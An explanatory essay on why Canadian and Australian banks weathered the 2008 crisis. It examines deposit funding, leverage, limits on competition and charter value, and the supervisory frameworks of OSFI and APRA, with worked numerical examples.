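Canadian banks got more of their money from households partly because they had few rivals for it. In the United States, the law limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits, so when inflation rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money to money-market funds, which could pay market rates. Canadian banks faced no such limit on savings accounts. By 1988, according to Bordo and colleagues, money-market funds held the equivalent of 14 per cent of bank deposits in the United States but only 0.7 per cent in Canada. The funds later became more popular in Canada, but by then banks could offer them too, and about half the money in them stayed with the banks.

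Ratnovski and Huang add that the large Canadian banks had branches across the country and could sell a household everything from a savings account to an investment fund. They also grew more slowly than American banks, and so needed less new funding. If a bank starts with $100 of assets and $65 of deposits, and both grow by 5 per cent a year, deposits will still fund 65 per cent of its assets after five years. If its assets grow by 12 per cent a year while deposits still grow by 5 per cent, the share falls to 47 per cent, and the bank has to borrow most of the difference from wholesale lenders.

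The capital rules may have contributed to this slower growth. A bank at the Canadian cap needs another $1 of capital for every $20 of assets it adds. Estevão and colleagues argue that the rules discouraged rapid growth, wholesale business and foreign expansion. But in the regression, growth before the crisis made no difference to how banks fared in it. If slower growth helped Canadian banks, it was probably by reducing their need for wholesale funding, and in that case the capital rules partly explain the banks' reliance on deposits.

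Still, none of the three capital limits required a bank to have any deposits. A bank with $5 of capital could have raised the other $95 through overnight loans and met all three. Banks have a reason to borrow this way because short-term lenders accept a lower interest rate. Ratnovski and Huang explain that these lenders accept less because they can withdraw their money before trouble arrives, leaving the losses to depositors, long-term investors or taxpayers. They propose taxing banks more heavily the more they depend on short-term borrowing, so that the banks bear more of the cost of the risk.

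### Average leverage and extreme leverage

Bordo and colleagues found evidence that casts doubt on the idea that low leverage saved Canada. When they counted investment banks as well as commercial banks, the American industry was less leveraged than the Canadian one. They accept that OSFI required more capital than the Basel minimum, but Canadian banks still had more assets per dollar of capital than American banks did on average.

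They reply that the average is misleading, because no Canadian bank was extremely leveraged, while an important part of the American system was. In a hypothetical country, banks have $1,000 of assets and $50 of capital, and each bank has a multiple of 20, meaning its assets are 20 times its capital. In a second country, ordinary banks have $900 of assets and $81 of capital, while investment banks have $100 of assets and only $3 of capital. The second country's banks look much safer, with a combined multiple of about 12. If all assets lost 4 per cent of their value, every bank in the first country would survive, though only just. The second country's ordinary banks would be in good shape, but its investment banks would lose $4, more than their entire capital. If other institutions had lent to them, or feared that someone else had, the trouble could spread quickly.

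This argument fits the events of 2008, when the failure of Lehman Brothers did far more damage than its size alone would suggest. American investment banks had rapidly increased their leverage in the early 2000s, and in 2004 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, let them raise it further, a decision that was much criticised. In Canada, OSFI supervised each big bank together with its investment dealer, so the dealer's assets counted towards the bank's assets-to-capital multiple. Bordo and colleagues trace the American arrangement to the country's long history of divided banking.

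The comparison is incomplete because it leaves out most of the shadow banking system. Bordo and colleagues wanted to include it but could not find adequate statistics. They point out that most such figures exist because firms have to report to a regulator, and no American regulator collected them for the whole system. Officials trying to measure leverage across American finance before 2008 would have had the same difficulty.

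### Australia's dependence on borrowed money

The funding explanation fits Australia much less well. Davis puts deposits at 43 per cent of Australian banks' liabilities in December 2006, down from 49 per cent seven years earlier. Bonds sold abroad made up another 12 per cent, and short-term paper sold abroad 6 per cent. The short-term paper came to roughly A$100 billion, which the banks had to keep renewing with foreign lenders. Australians held much of their savings in pension funds, partly because the law required contributions, so banks had to borrow elsewhere to fund their loans.

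The 43 per cent figure makes the banks look somewhat weaker than they were, because the total includes shareholders' equity. Without equity, deposits were about 52 per cent of what the banks owed. Jackson's tables, which measure deposits differently, put them at between 52 per cent of assets at National Australia Bank and 74 per cent at Westpac, whose share was higher than that of any Canadian bank listed. National Australia and Commonwealth Bank were only just above 50 per cent, the level at which the regression predicts larger falls in share prices. The four Australian banks also had liquid assets of only 9 to 11 per cent of their liabilities, compared with 24 to 32 per cent at the Canadian banks. The Australian banks' equity was somewhat higher, at 5.3 to 5.9 per cent of assets, but probably not by enough to make up for both weaknesses.

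Australian deposits had less formal protection than Canadian ones. Before the crisis Australia had no deposit insurance scheme, although the law gave depositors first claim on a failed bank's Australian assets. In a 2006 survey for the Reserve Bank, 60 per cent of respondents thought the government would compensate them at least partly if their bank failed. Foreign lenders ranked behind depositors for repayment if an Australian bank failed, which gave them a good reason to withdraw early.

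Yet Australian banks went on borrowing abroad. Their bonds outstanding there rose from A$257 billion in March 2008 to A$366 billion two years later, helped by a government guarantee of their debts. The tables in Jackson's report list a guarantee of liabilities among the rescue measures for Bank of Ireland, but leave the entries for the Australian banks blank. This gives the false impression that the Australian banks got through the crisis without government help.

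## A few large banks protected from competition

A handful of banks dominated each country's system, and both governments restricted who could buy them. Some economists think this is why the banks stayed out of trouble. Secure profits may have given them little reason to take big risks, and a small number of banks may have been easier to supervise. The argument is awkward for governments, which usually want banks to compete because competition makes loans cheaper and raises the interest paid on savings.

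### How Canada came to have so few banks

Bordo and colleagues trace the difference between Canada and the United States to who could license a bank. The British North America Act of 1867, which created Canada, gave the federal government sole power over banking. The American Constitution gave the federal government power over coinage but did not mention banks, so the states continued to license them. To protect their own banks, states kept out branches of banks from other states, and many prohibited branches altogether.

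In 1929 Canada had 11 banks with large branch networks, while the United States had more than 25,000 single-office banks, according to *Bank Capital and Implicit Government Support* (Wagster 2008). A single-office bank in farm country might depend on one crop. If a bad harvest makes 20 per cent of the loans in a county worthless, a bank that lends only there loses 20 per cent of its loans and probably fails, while a national bank with a fiftieth of its loans in the county loses 0.4 per cent of its loans.

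Canada nearly adopted the American system of local banks without branches, which its finance minister proposed in 1869 with the support of the Bank of Montreal. The other banks and many business groups objected, the minister resigned, and his successor kept branch banking. Parliament later made it harder to start a bank, and by 1900 a new bank needed $500,000 of subscribed capital. Five large banks dominated Canadian banking by 1920.

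American local banks were too small to finance railways and steelworks, so companies sold shares and bonds to investors through investment banks. In the 1840s, newspapers in at least five American cities printed interest rates for companies' short-term debt. No Canadian newspaper did so in the nineteenth century, because Canadian companies borrowed from their banks. Bordo and colleagues see these lightly regulated American markets as the origin of the shadow banking system.

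Canadian banks later took over the businesses that might have become a shadow banking system. In the 1960s they bought control of mortgage lenders. In 1987 a new law let them own securities dealers, and within a year four of the five largest banks had each bought one of the four big dealers, while the fifth had started its own. When the United States removed its barrier between commercial and investment banking in 1999, many people expected commercial banks to absorb the investment banks there too. But American investment banks were already far more important than Canadian dealers had been, and they expanded instead.

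Bordo and colleagues call the Canadian arrangement a "Grand Bargain". The government protected a few Canadian banks from competition, especially from American banks, and the Canadian banks accepted tough regulation in return. Since they also owned the main mortgage lenders and dealers, little risk could build up where OSFI had no authority.

National branches protect a bank from a local disaster, but they can't have mattered much in 2008, because the American housing bust was widespread and some American banks already had branches from coast to coast. The better explanation is that Canada's mortgage lenders and dealers belonged to supervised banks. Canada's banks could buy the dealers partly because they were so large. A country with thirty smaller, competing banks could in principle have the same arrangement, but its banks might not have managed the purchases.

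Banks still face local risk, however. Three American banks with combined assets of US$548 billion failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank, which depended heavily on technology companies. The C.D. Howe Institute judged the immediate effects on Canada to be minor.

### Did the structure save Canada in the 1930s?

Bordo and colleagues argue that 2008 was only the latest of many crises that Canada avoided. The United States had major banking panics in 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907, and Canada had none. Between 1881 and 1900, though, Canadian depositors lost 0.16 per cent of their deposits a year, about the same as American depositors. The difference was that one bank's failure in Canada did not start runs on others.

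Having only a few banks may help because they can organise a rescue among themselves. When the Sovereign Bank became insolvent in 1908, twelve other banks agreed to cover its debts and no panic followed. Bordo and colleagues report that the twelve lost nothing. However, Carr, Mathewson and Quigley (1995), in *Stability in the Absence of Deposit Insurance*, cite an accountant's later estimate that the Sovereign's assets fell $400,000 to $500,000 short. They add that the banks never attempted such a rescue again.

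The most severe test was the Great Depression, when thousands of American banks closed but no Canadian bank failed, although Canada's economy shrank about as much. Kryzanowski and Roberts (1993), in *Canadian Banking Solvency, 1922-1940*, dispute that this showed strength. If a bank with $10 of capital holds a bond that cost $100 and would now sell for $85, its loss on the bond exceeds its capital, but it appears solvent if its accounts still value the bond at $100. Kryzanowski and Roberts restated the banks' balance sheets at market values and concluded that only one surviving bank was solvent during the Depression.

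They attribute the absence of failures to forbearance, meaning officials let insolvent banks stay open. In their account, the government stood ready to lend to the banks, encouraged weak ones to merge early with healthier ones, and implicitly guaranteed all deposits.

Carr and colleagues found little sign of such a guarantee in government and banking archives. Twelve Canadian banks failed between 1890 and 1966, and depositors lost money in six of those failures. When the Home Bank failed in 1923, its depositors recovered only 47 per cent of what it owed them, even with some government compensation. Carr and colleagues also used auditors' working papers to argue that the Bank of Nova Scotia was solvent throughout the 1930s. Kryzanowski and Roberts replied in *Perspectives on Canadian Bank Insolvency during the 1930s* (1999) that this evidence was consistent with forbearance, once one valued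 assets at market prices and allowed for the incentives of officials and accountants.

Wagster's estimates support a narrower version of the forbearance argument. He studied eight Canadian banks between 1926 and 1934 and found that the four larger ones were insolvent at market values only in 1932 and 1933. The four smaller ones had no equity left in those two years. He credits the banks' earlier stability to a 30.5 per cent increase in their capital between 1927 and 1930. The larger banks coped no better than the smaller ones with the stock-market crash of 1929 or Britain's departure from the gold standard in 1931, which is some evidence against the benefits of size. But all eight banks had branches, so the study does not show how single-office banks would have done.

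The Home Bank's depositors lost money in 1923, but the government might have acted differently in 1932, when nearly every bank may have been in trouble. If Wagster is right, the 1930s are weak evidence that large branch banks stay solvent in a severe slump. They may instead show that a government can keep a few such banks open for two bad years without a panic.

### Limits on mergers and ownership

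Australia's "four pillars" policy prohibits mergers among the four major banks. A 1972 law also limited any single shareholder to 15 per cent of a bank, as Davis notes. In Canada, finance minister Paul Martin rejected two proposed mergers in December 1998, one between Royal Bank and Bank of Montreal and the other between CIBC and Toronto-Dominion. Together, the mergers would have reduced the Big Six to four.

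These decisions left customers with more banks to choose from, but they protected the banks' managers from one kind of competition, the threat of takeover. If a bank's profits disappoint investors, its share price falls, and a rival may buy it and dismiss its managers. Managers who fear this have a reason to take risks that raise profits quickly. Bell and Hindmoor (2016), in *Competition, Systemic Risk and Financial Stability*, quote Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, who believed that the limits had reduced competition "to a sustainable level" and kept banks from taking too much risk.

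Davis is less certain. He calls the effect of the four pillars policy on risk-taking an unanswered question and suggests that secure boards may have been more conservative. The policy did not stop the major banks from buying smaller ones. In late 2008 Commonwealth Bank took over Bankwest, and Westpac bought St. George, then the fifth-largest bank. The four banks' share of Australian bank assets rose from 65 per cent in March 2007 to 73 per cent three years later.

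### Why a profitable bank might refuse a gamble

A bank's charter value is the future profit it would lose by failing. Suppose shareholders have $2 billion of capital in a bank, and its managers are considering an investment with a 95 per cent chance of earning $300 million and a 5 per cent chance of ruining the bank. The expected gain is $285 million. If the shareholders have only their capital to lose, the expected loss is 5 per cent of $2 billion, or $100 million, so they favour the investment.

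Now suppose that limited competition lets the bank earn $500 million a year more than its shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If they value future income at a discount rate of 10 per cent, this stream of extra profit is worth $5 billion. Failure would cost them $7 billion in all, and 5 per cent of that is $350 million, so they prefer to refuse. More generally, the bank refuses when

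*p* × (capital + charter value) > (1 − *p*) × gain,

where *p* is the chance of failure. In this example the charter value has to be more than $3.7 billion.

| Shareholders' position | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charter value | $285m | $100m | Gamble |
| $500m of extra profit a year | $285m | $350m | Refuse |
| Competition cuts the extra profit to $250m a year | $285m | $225m | Gamble |
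| $500m a year, but an even chance that a rescue would spare shareholders | $285m | $175m | Gamble |

These figures exclude the losses of depositors and other creditors if the bank fails. Shareholders don't bear these losses, so a gamble that suits them can still be bad for everyone else.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used charter value to explain why serious problems appeared in American banking only in the early 1980s. Since the 1930s, banks had paid the same rate for deposit insurance however risky they were, which gave them a reason to gamble with insured money. Keeley hypothesised that limits on competition had earlier kept charter values high, and that as competition reduced them, banks took riskier assets and held less capital. Keeley tested this in an earlier working paper with the same title, using 85 large banking organisations between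 1970 and 1986, and found that measures of risk rose as charter values fell.

Causation could partly run the other way, because investors will pay less for the shares of a bank that has made bad loans. The finding is also hard to apply to 2008. A rough measure of charter value is the market price of a bank's shares divided by the capital in its accounts. Davis puts this ratio at about 2 for Australian banks over the decade, rising to 3 by 2007. But banks in other countries had similar ratios before the crisis, and many of them took big risks anyway.

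A defender of the theory could answer that those banks' share prices included the profits investors expected from structured credit. A bank could earn those profits only by taking the gamble, so they gave it no reason to refuse. This answer is reasonable, but it means that share prices alone cannot show which banks had safe profits to lose.

### Enough profit from ordinary lending

The political scientists Bell and Hindmoor put more weight on the pressures bankers faced before the crisis. In Britain, the gap between the interest rate banks charged borrowers and the rate they paid depositors fell from 3.9 percentage points in 1979 to 1.1 in 2006. Many British and American banks tried to make up the lost income by borrowing heavily to trade mortgage securities.

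Shareholders could punish a bank that took less risk than its rivals. In 2004 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley earned a 15.8 per cent return on shareholders' equity, while its rival Goldman Sachs earned 16.9 per cent. The following year a group of shareholders and former managers publicly attacked Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Philip Purcell, for weak returns. His successor expanded in residential mortgages and other risky businesses. At HBOS, a large British mortgage lender, the head of retail banking reportedly refused to introduce riskier mortgages after the bank lost market share in 2007. He resigned a few months later, and the bank went on to offer loans of up to 125 per cent of a home's value.

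Australia's major banks earned about 15 per cent on equity through the decade, by Davis's figures, so they were hardly more profitable than Morgan Stanley under Purcell. But they relied more on ordinary loans, which made up 72 per cent of their assets on average, compared with 28 per cent at Barclays in Britain. Ric Battellino of the Reserve Bank of Australia said the banks could expand by 15 per cent a year (enough to double in size in five years) without taking on new risks.

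Australian banks still faced growing competition. Davis reports that their interest margins narrowed by about three-quarters of a percentage point between 2000 and the crisis. Refinancing rose from about 20 per cent of home-loan approvals to about 30 per cent, which suggests that many borrowers were looking for better deals. Rapid growth in lending helped offset the narrower margins. If a bank's margin falls from 3 per cent to 2.25 per cent while its loans double, its net interest income still rises by half. The banks' safe profits therefore depended on Australians continuing to borrow more. If the housing boom had ended earlier, the banks might have turned to the same securities as their British and American rivals.

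Bell and Hindmoor also recognise exceptions. They class National Australia Bank and CIBC as relatively bad banks in good systems, and JP Morgan and Wells Fargo as relatively good banks in a bad one, so national market conditions clearly left managers some choice. In 2016 Bell and Hindmoor were still planning to test their argument formally. Among other things, they wanted to check whether the banks with the narrowest margins had taken the largest risks, and whether managers with disappointing results kept their jobs more often in Canada and Australia.

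*Masters of the Universe, Slaves of the Market*, an LSE article about research into what drove bankers, treats lax regulation as a contributing factor but not a main one. This conflicts with the view that strong supervisors saved Canada and Australia, although supervisors may have found it easier to restrain banks that were already earning good profits.

Research on larger groups of countries has produced conflicting results. Bell and Hindmoor cite some studies in which competition makes banks riskier and others in which concentrated systems have more failures. One explanation for the second result is that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which makes borrowers more likely to default. Concentration is also a poor measure of competition, since four large banks may compete hard for customers. Charles Goode, a former chairman of ANZ, told Bell and Hindmoor that the countries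 that came through the crisis well had three or four major domestic banks, but his examples did not include concentrated systems that failed, such as Iceland's.

### Banks too big to fail

The managers of a bank that holds a large share of a country's deposits have less reason to fear failure if they expect the government to rescue it. In the last row of the table, a 50% chance of rescue makes the gamble attractive again, even though the bank has just as much future profit to protect.

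Investors value such protection. When the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises many American banks, announced that some were too big to fail and would have all their deposits insured, those banks' shares rose and other banks' shares fell, according to *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (1990). This does not prove that the protected banks then took more risk. Australians also had some reason to expect government help. After the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, the government provided up to A$640 million to compensate its policyholders, and Davis thinks this strengthened the belief that it would support other supervised institutions.

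A rescue can protect creditors even if shareholders lose everything. Shareholders who expect to be wiped out still have reason to refuse the gamble in the example, but creditors who expect to be repaid have less reason to charge a risky bank more or to stop lending to it. Large banks are likely to have both the most charter value, which encourages caution, and the best prospect of rescue, which discourages it. The theory therefore does not predict whether a concentrated system will be safe. Much depends on whether supervisors can stop the banks from using cheap borrowing to take larger risks, so the regulation in Canada's bargain matters as much as the protection.

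### Why a few banks may be easier to supervise

Having few banks might help supervisors even if it did nothing to make bankers cautious. A supervisor with 300 examiners could assign 50 to each of six banks and keep them there long enough to learn the business. With 6,000 banks, each examiner would have to cover 20. These numbers overstate the advantage, because a bank with a sixth of the country's assets takes far more work to understand than a village lender. But senior officials can know the managers of six banks personally, compare the six closely, and notice when one bank starts doing something different.

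A system with few banks also has simpler links between them. Four banks that lend to one another form 6 pairs, while 50 banks form 1,225. Davis suggests that the small number of major participants in Australia's interbank market may have reduced uncertainty about who was exposed to whom.

The number of supervisors matters too. An American national bank answered to three federal agencies, and a bank that found federal rules too strict could switch to a state licence. Bordo and colleagues suspect that competition between agencies for banks weakened oversight overall. A large Canadian bank could not avoid OSFI by switching to another supervisor. However, this advantage comes from having a single supervisor, which a country with many banks could also have.

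Supervisory mistakes do more damage in a concentrated system. If a supervisor misjudges one of 6,000 small banks, the deposit insurer can probably cover the loss, but misjudging one of four major banks endangers the whole economy. Davis also warns that the four Australian banks funded themselves in similar ways, so a loss of confidence in one could spread to the others.

### What customers paid

The evidence is mixed on whether protection from competition makes banking more expensive. In earlier research covering 1880 to 1980, Bordo and colleagues found that Canadian banks did not have wider interest margins than American ones and earned similar returns on equity. They suggested that the United States had paid heavily to support an unstable system. They left open whether Canadian customers had paid more since the 1980s, when the banks absorbed the securities dealers.

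The International Monetary Fund estimated that Australian banks earned 27.9 per cent on equity between 2005 and 2007, compared with an average of 16.9 per cent in 30 other advanced economies. The Reserve Bank of Australia compared large banks in Australia, Canada, the euro area, Britain and the United States, and found no substantial differences before the crisis. Davis, who reports both findings, considers such international comparisons extremely hazardous.

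The Australia Institute's *Money and Power*, a paper in favour of tighter bank regulation, puts the big four's underlying profits at almost 3 per cent of national output, up from less than 1 per cent 25 years earlier, and attributes the rise to concentration. But Australians had also borrowed more, which would itself have raised profits relative to output. Bank assets grew by about 30 per cent relative to output between 2000 and 2007 alone. Still, Australian banks had A$1.65 trillion of domestic assets in March 2007, so even an extra tenth of a percentage point in their margins would have cost customers about A$1.65 billion a year.

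An Australian House of Representatives committee reported on banking competition in November 2008, and a Senate committee began another inquiry in 2010. The government then proposed to ban fees for leaving a mortgage early and to act against banks that signalled interest-rate changes to one another. In Canada, the C.D. Howe Institute has considered more radical ways to make the system stable and failing banks easier to deal with, and concluded that they would make financial services more expensive.

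Slower innovation is another possible drawback, but it is harder to measure. American steelmakers used more long-term debt than Canadian ones, and Bordo and colleagues think the larger American securities markets may have helped new industries grow faster. Being slow to adopt new products probably also limited Canada's exposure to subprime lending.

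## Supervisors with stronger powers and closer contact

Bankers can still lose money in many ways under capital rules and limits on competition, so much depends on their supervisors. Admirers of OSFI and APRA say both had learned from earlier failures, could intervene long before a bank ran out of capital, and were willing to annoy bankers during a boom.

Before 2008, most countries followed broadly the same international rules but supervised their banks differently, according to *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010), a paper by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. Supervision is therefore an obvious possible reason why some countries fared better than others in the crisis.

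### The failures that shaped OSFI and APRA

Two young Alberta banks, the Canadian Commercial Bank and the Northland Bank, collapsed in September 1985. They were the first Canadian banks to fail since the Home Bank in 1923. Both had lent heavily to property developers and energy companies in western Canada, many of which could not repay after the recession of the early 1980s. Governments, the deposit insurer and the large banks had arranged a C$255 million rescue of Canadian Commercial in March 1985, but it was not enough to save the bank.

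The two banks' accounts had made their bad loans look much better than they were. Suppose a developer owes a bank $10 million and cannot pay $1 million of interest. The bank adds the interest to the loan, counts it as income, and values the developer's building at $11 million because it expects property prices to recover. If the building would sell for only $6 million today, the bank is reporting a profit while its accounts overstate the loan's value by $5 million.

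Willard Estey, the Supreme Court judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the Inspector General of Banks, then the supervisor, for relying too much on the banks' managers and auditors and doing too little about signs of trouble. In 1987 the government merged the Inspector General's office with the federal Department of Insurance to create OSFI. OSFI introduced a guide in 1995 to show institutions how it would respond as their condition worsened.

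The failure that shaped APRA was the March 2001 collapse of HIH, Australia's second-largest general insurer. Its liquidators put the shortfall at up to A$5.3 billion. An insurer collects premiums upfront and pays many of the claims years later, so it can report profits for a long time by underestimating future claims, as HIH had done on a large scale.

Neville Owen, the judge who led the royal commission into the collapse, did not think APRA had caused it. But he found that APRA had missed warning signs and been slow to act. He urged it to become more sceptical and, where necessary, aggressive. The government replaced APRA's part-time board with full-time executives in 2003, and Laker became chairman.

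APRA had already begun to change. In October 2002, six months before Owen reported, it introduced one system for rating institutions and another for deciding how to respond to the ratings. IOPS (2012), a case study that APRA prepared for the International Organisation of Pension Supervisors, describes the supervisory improvements after HIH as not directly related to the failure. That is hard to accept entirely, since the new systems aimed at quick and consistent action against troubled institutions, which APRA had failed to take at HIH.

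### How OSFI rates a bank

OSFI begins with a bank's significant activities, such as mortgage lending or securities trading. It judges the inherent risk of each, then the quality of the bank's risk management, and combines the two into a rating for net risk. Mondaq's *OSFI releases updated supervisory framework*, a summary of the 2010 version, explains that OSFI assesses both the people who run an activity day to day and those who oversee them.

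Suppose two banks lend heavily to property developers, a business with high inherent risk. The first bank gets independent valuations and lets its risk managers veto loans, while the second accepts the developers' own valuations. The second bank should get a worse net risk rating, even if both have reported the same profits and no losses so far.

FICOM's *Supervisory Framework* (2012) describes a similar system that British Columbia's supervisor used to rate credit unions and insurers, and it shows how much judgement this takes. Staff assessed each activity's inherent risk before considering any controls, and expected stronger controls where the risk was higher. They also judged how important each activity was to the whole institution. A small trading desk could therefore have a high net risk without giving the institution a high overall risk rating, if its possible losses were also small.

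OSFI combines the net risks of a bank's activities in the same general way, then considers whether the bank's earnings, capital and liquidity are adequate for that level of risk. It then gives the bank a composite rating of low, moderate, above average or high. OSFI began sharing these ratings with some institutions in 2002, according to Canadian Underwriter, an insurance trade magazine.

If the assessment reveals serious weaknesses, OSFI places the bank in one of four stages. An older edition of OSFI's *The Intervention Process* lists what it may do in each:

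| Stage | OSFI's conclusion | Examples of what OSFI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Not staged | The bank can withstand most ordinary setbacks | Review the bank regularly, read its board minutes, and send its findings to management and the head of the audit committee |
| 1. Early warning | Weaknesses could become serious if the bank ignores them | Require more capital, restrict the bank's business, or sign an agreement with it on repairs |
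| 2. Risk to viability | The bank is vulnerable to bad conditions but in no immediate danger | Order a second audit at the bank's expense, set deadlines for repairs, and plan how to take control quickly |
| 3. Viability in serious doubt | The bank has not fixed its problems and is getting worse | Station staff at the bank, send in specialists to value its loans, and press the board to consider a sale |
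| 4. Failure imminent | The bank cannot meet its capital requirements or soon will not | Take control of the bank and ask the Attorney General to seek a court order to wind it up |

OSFI can demand more capital or restrict a bank's business at the first stage, while the bank is still solvent and probably profitable. Early action matters because by the time losses appear in a bank's accounts, its shareholders may have little left to lose and a strong incentive to take big risks. The banks that failed in the mid-1980s kept reporting reassuring figures until little of their value was left.

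The stages are guidelines, so OSFI can use a measure earlier or later than the table suggests. The finance minister can stop it from taking control of a bank by advising that this would be against the public interest. Discretion lets OSFI adapt to an unusual case but also allows delay, which was part of the problem in 1985. OSFI has since tied the stages more closely to its ratings. Under the latest guide, a rating of 5 on an eight-point scale puts a bank in the first stage and an 8 puts it in the last, according to Wealth Professional's *OSFI sharpens escalation playbook for Canadian banks and wealth arms*.

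The dates also limit how much of the Canadian result these powers can explain. OSFI revised its guide for deposit-taking institutions in February 2008, and Mondaq's *OSFI and CDIC's new intervention arsenal* called the new approach much more aggressive. But by then the banks had already made the loans and bought the securities they would hold during the crisis. Any influence supervisors had on those decisions must have come from the 1995 guide and OSFI's ordinary dealings with the banks.

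### APRA's scores and required responses

APRA quantified its judgements more than OSFI did. Its rating system was called the Probability and Impact Rating System (PAIRS), and its response system was called the Supervisory Oversight and Response System (SOARS).

Under PAIRS, a supervisor scores an institution from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) in nine areas, including its board, its liquidity and its lending. In six of them, the supervisor gives one score for inherent risk and another for how well the institution controls it, then takes the average. If a bank scores 2.6 for the inherent risk of its lending and 1.4 for its controls, its net score for credit risk is 2.0. The supervisor also weights each area, and the nine weights add up to 100 per cent. If credit risk has a weight of 30 per cent, it adds 0.6 to this bank's total score.

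The supervisor separately scores the bank's ability to absorb losses. Surplus capital usually counts for half of this score, and earnings and access to new capital count for a quarter each. The supervisor uses all of this to give the bank an overall score, also between 0 and 4, for the risk that its losses will exceed what it can absorb.

APRA's *Probability and Impact Rating System* (2018) gives the next two steps:

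probability index = (overall score)⁴

attention index = √(probability index × impact index)

The impact index measures how much damage the institution's failure would do, based mainly on its size. APRA chose the fourth power because it roughly matches the record of the credit-rating agencies, in which the chance of default rises more and more steeply as ratings get worse. The table shows the results for an institution whose failure would have a high impact (an index of 22.5) and one whose failure would have an extreme impact (225):

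| Overall score | Probability rating | Probability index | Attention index, high impact | Attention index, extreme impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Low | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1.5 | Lower medium | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 2.0 | Upper medium | 16 | 19 | 60 |
| 3.0 | High | 81 | 43 | 135 |
| 4.0 | Extreme | 256 | 76 | 240 |

For example, a score of 2.0 gives a probability index of 2⁴, or 16. For a high-impact institution, the attention index is √(16 × 22.5), or about 19. If the score worsens to 3.0, the probability index rises fivefold and the attention index more than doubles. APRA used the attention index to plan where its staff should spend their time.

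Under SOARS, the two ratings determined which of four responses APRA had to make, as its *Supervisory Oversight and Response System* (2017) explains. Under "Normal", APRA carried out routine reviews. Under "Oversight", it watched the institution closely and usually tried to persuade it to fix its problems. Under "Mandated Improvement", it required a repair plan with deadlines, and it could also demand more capital or new managers, or limit growth. Under "Restructure", it could appoint someone to run the institution, force a merger or withdraw the licence.

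APRA responded earlier to problems at the largest institutions. From 2008 it classed the failure of any institution with A$40 billion or more in assets as having an extreme impact, and all four major banks were far above that line. Suppose a credit union with A$1 billion of assets and a bank with A$200 billion both score 2.0, which makes their probability of failure "upper medium". The credit union goes into Oversight, but the bank, because of its size, goes into Mandated Improvement. If both were rated "high", the credit union would move to Mandated Improvement and the bank to Restructure.

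Inquiries in both countries had found that officials saw problems and did nothing. A required response makes that harder, but a supervisor who wants to avoid a confrontation can still give the bank a score of 1.5 instead of 2.0. To guard against this, APRA required supervisors to justify each score in writing and a senior manager to approve the rating. Groups of staff also met to compare the scores of six to ten similar institutions, and could challenge a score but not change it.

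In the IOPS case study, APRA also acknowledged that PAIRS ratings were largely a matter of judgement, that validating them would always be difficult, and that staff might treat the system as a checklist. An institution could also have a serious weakness that did not fit any of the categories. A supervisor who misunderstood a product would have entered a wrong score, and the fourth power would have made the error larger.

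APRA also did not have the whole system in place during the boom. Between 2002 and 2007, supervisors used an earlier model with the same broad structure but less detail about how well a bank controlled each risk. The version that scored risks and controls separately for each type of risk dates from early 2008.

### What APRA did in practice

The clearest example of APRA's new style is its handling of National Australia Bank. In January 2004 the bank revealed that traders on its currency-options desk had hidden losses by entering false trades. The losses came to A$360 million, about a tenth of a year's profit, so the bank was in no danger of failing. APRA still investigated, and published a highly critical report in March.

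APRA ordered the bank to raise its target for total capital to 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It also withdrew the bank's permission to use its own model to calculate capital for market risk, and kept the currency-options desk closed to proprietary trading and corporate customers. These orders were to stand until the bank had repaired its controls. The chairman and chief executive had already resigned.

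The case also shows the limits of supervision. APRA had examined the bank's trading business in 2002. In January 2003, a year before the losses came out, it sent the chairman a letter warning about weak controls, but the bank did not fix them in time. APRA's harsher response in 2004 probably did more to get the attention of other banks' boards.

APRA's work on mortgages was more preventive. In 2003 it tested whether about 120 lenders could withstand a 30 per cent fall in house prices and a sharp rise in defaults. It concluded that most would stay above their minimum capital requirements and that none would become insolvent. The test also drew attention to how much the lenders relied on mortgage insurers, which would face many claims at once in a housing crash.

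Because of what it found, APRA raised the capital that lenders had to hold against some riskier low-documentation loans, and later strengthened the capital rules for mortgage insurers. It had looked for a weakness before anyone lost money, but no housing crash followed to test its estimate.

It is much harder to find a published case in which OSFI or APRA refused to let a bank sell a product or set up a particular structure. At the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2011 conference, one participant claimed that Australian regulators would not have permitted the way large American investment banks funded themselves. This is plausible, but no Australian bank seems to have tested it. In the nearest documented example, APRA withdrew National Australia Bank's model after the losses.

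Secrecy may be part of the reason. APRA does not publish its ratings or required responses, and it uses its legal powers to stop institutions from disclosing them, because news of a bad rating could cause the loss of confidence that supervision is meant to prevent. If a supervisor talks a bank out of a dangerous product, outsiders usually never find out. Supporters of OSFI and APRA can therefore reasonably say that much of the agencies' best work is hidden from the public, but the claim is hard to check for the same reason.

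### Attitudes before the crisis

Remolona, who worked at the Bank for International Settlements, thought the difference in supervision deserved more emphasis than it usually got. He believed Australian officials stood out because they worried more about the system as a whole, not because they were more skilled. Supervisors in the United States and Europe had come to believe that markets were efficient, and gave banks the benefit of the doubt when they expanded into those markets.

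Remolona supported this with official statements from 2007. In April the IMF judged that the trouble in subprime mortgages was unlikely to threaten the financial system. It cited stress tests, run by investment banks, in which most investors in subprime securities would avoid losses even if house prices across the United States fell by more than they ever had. In July the Federal Reserve, one of the American bank supervisors, reported that large investment banks had suffered "modest hits to their earnings" from subprime mortgages. It added that most large deposit-taking institutions seemed less affected, partly because they were diversified and had made few subprime loans.

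The Reserve Bank of Australia had sounded more pessimistic in March. It described the possibility that favourable conditions were "inexorably sowing the seeds of [their] own demise", and warned that the longer people underestimated risk, the greater the eventual disruption could be.

The contrast is real, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The Reserve Bank presented its warning as "a decidedly more pessimistic view" and did not adopt it as a forecast. APRA supervised the banks, so the quotation does not show what the examiners thought. With hindsight, it is also easy to find one prescient sentence in years of official reports. A better test would compare all the warnings each institution gave over the decade, including warnings of problems that never occurred.

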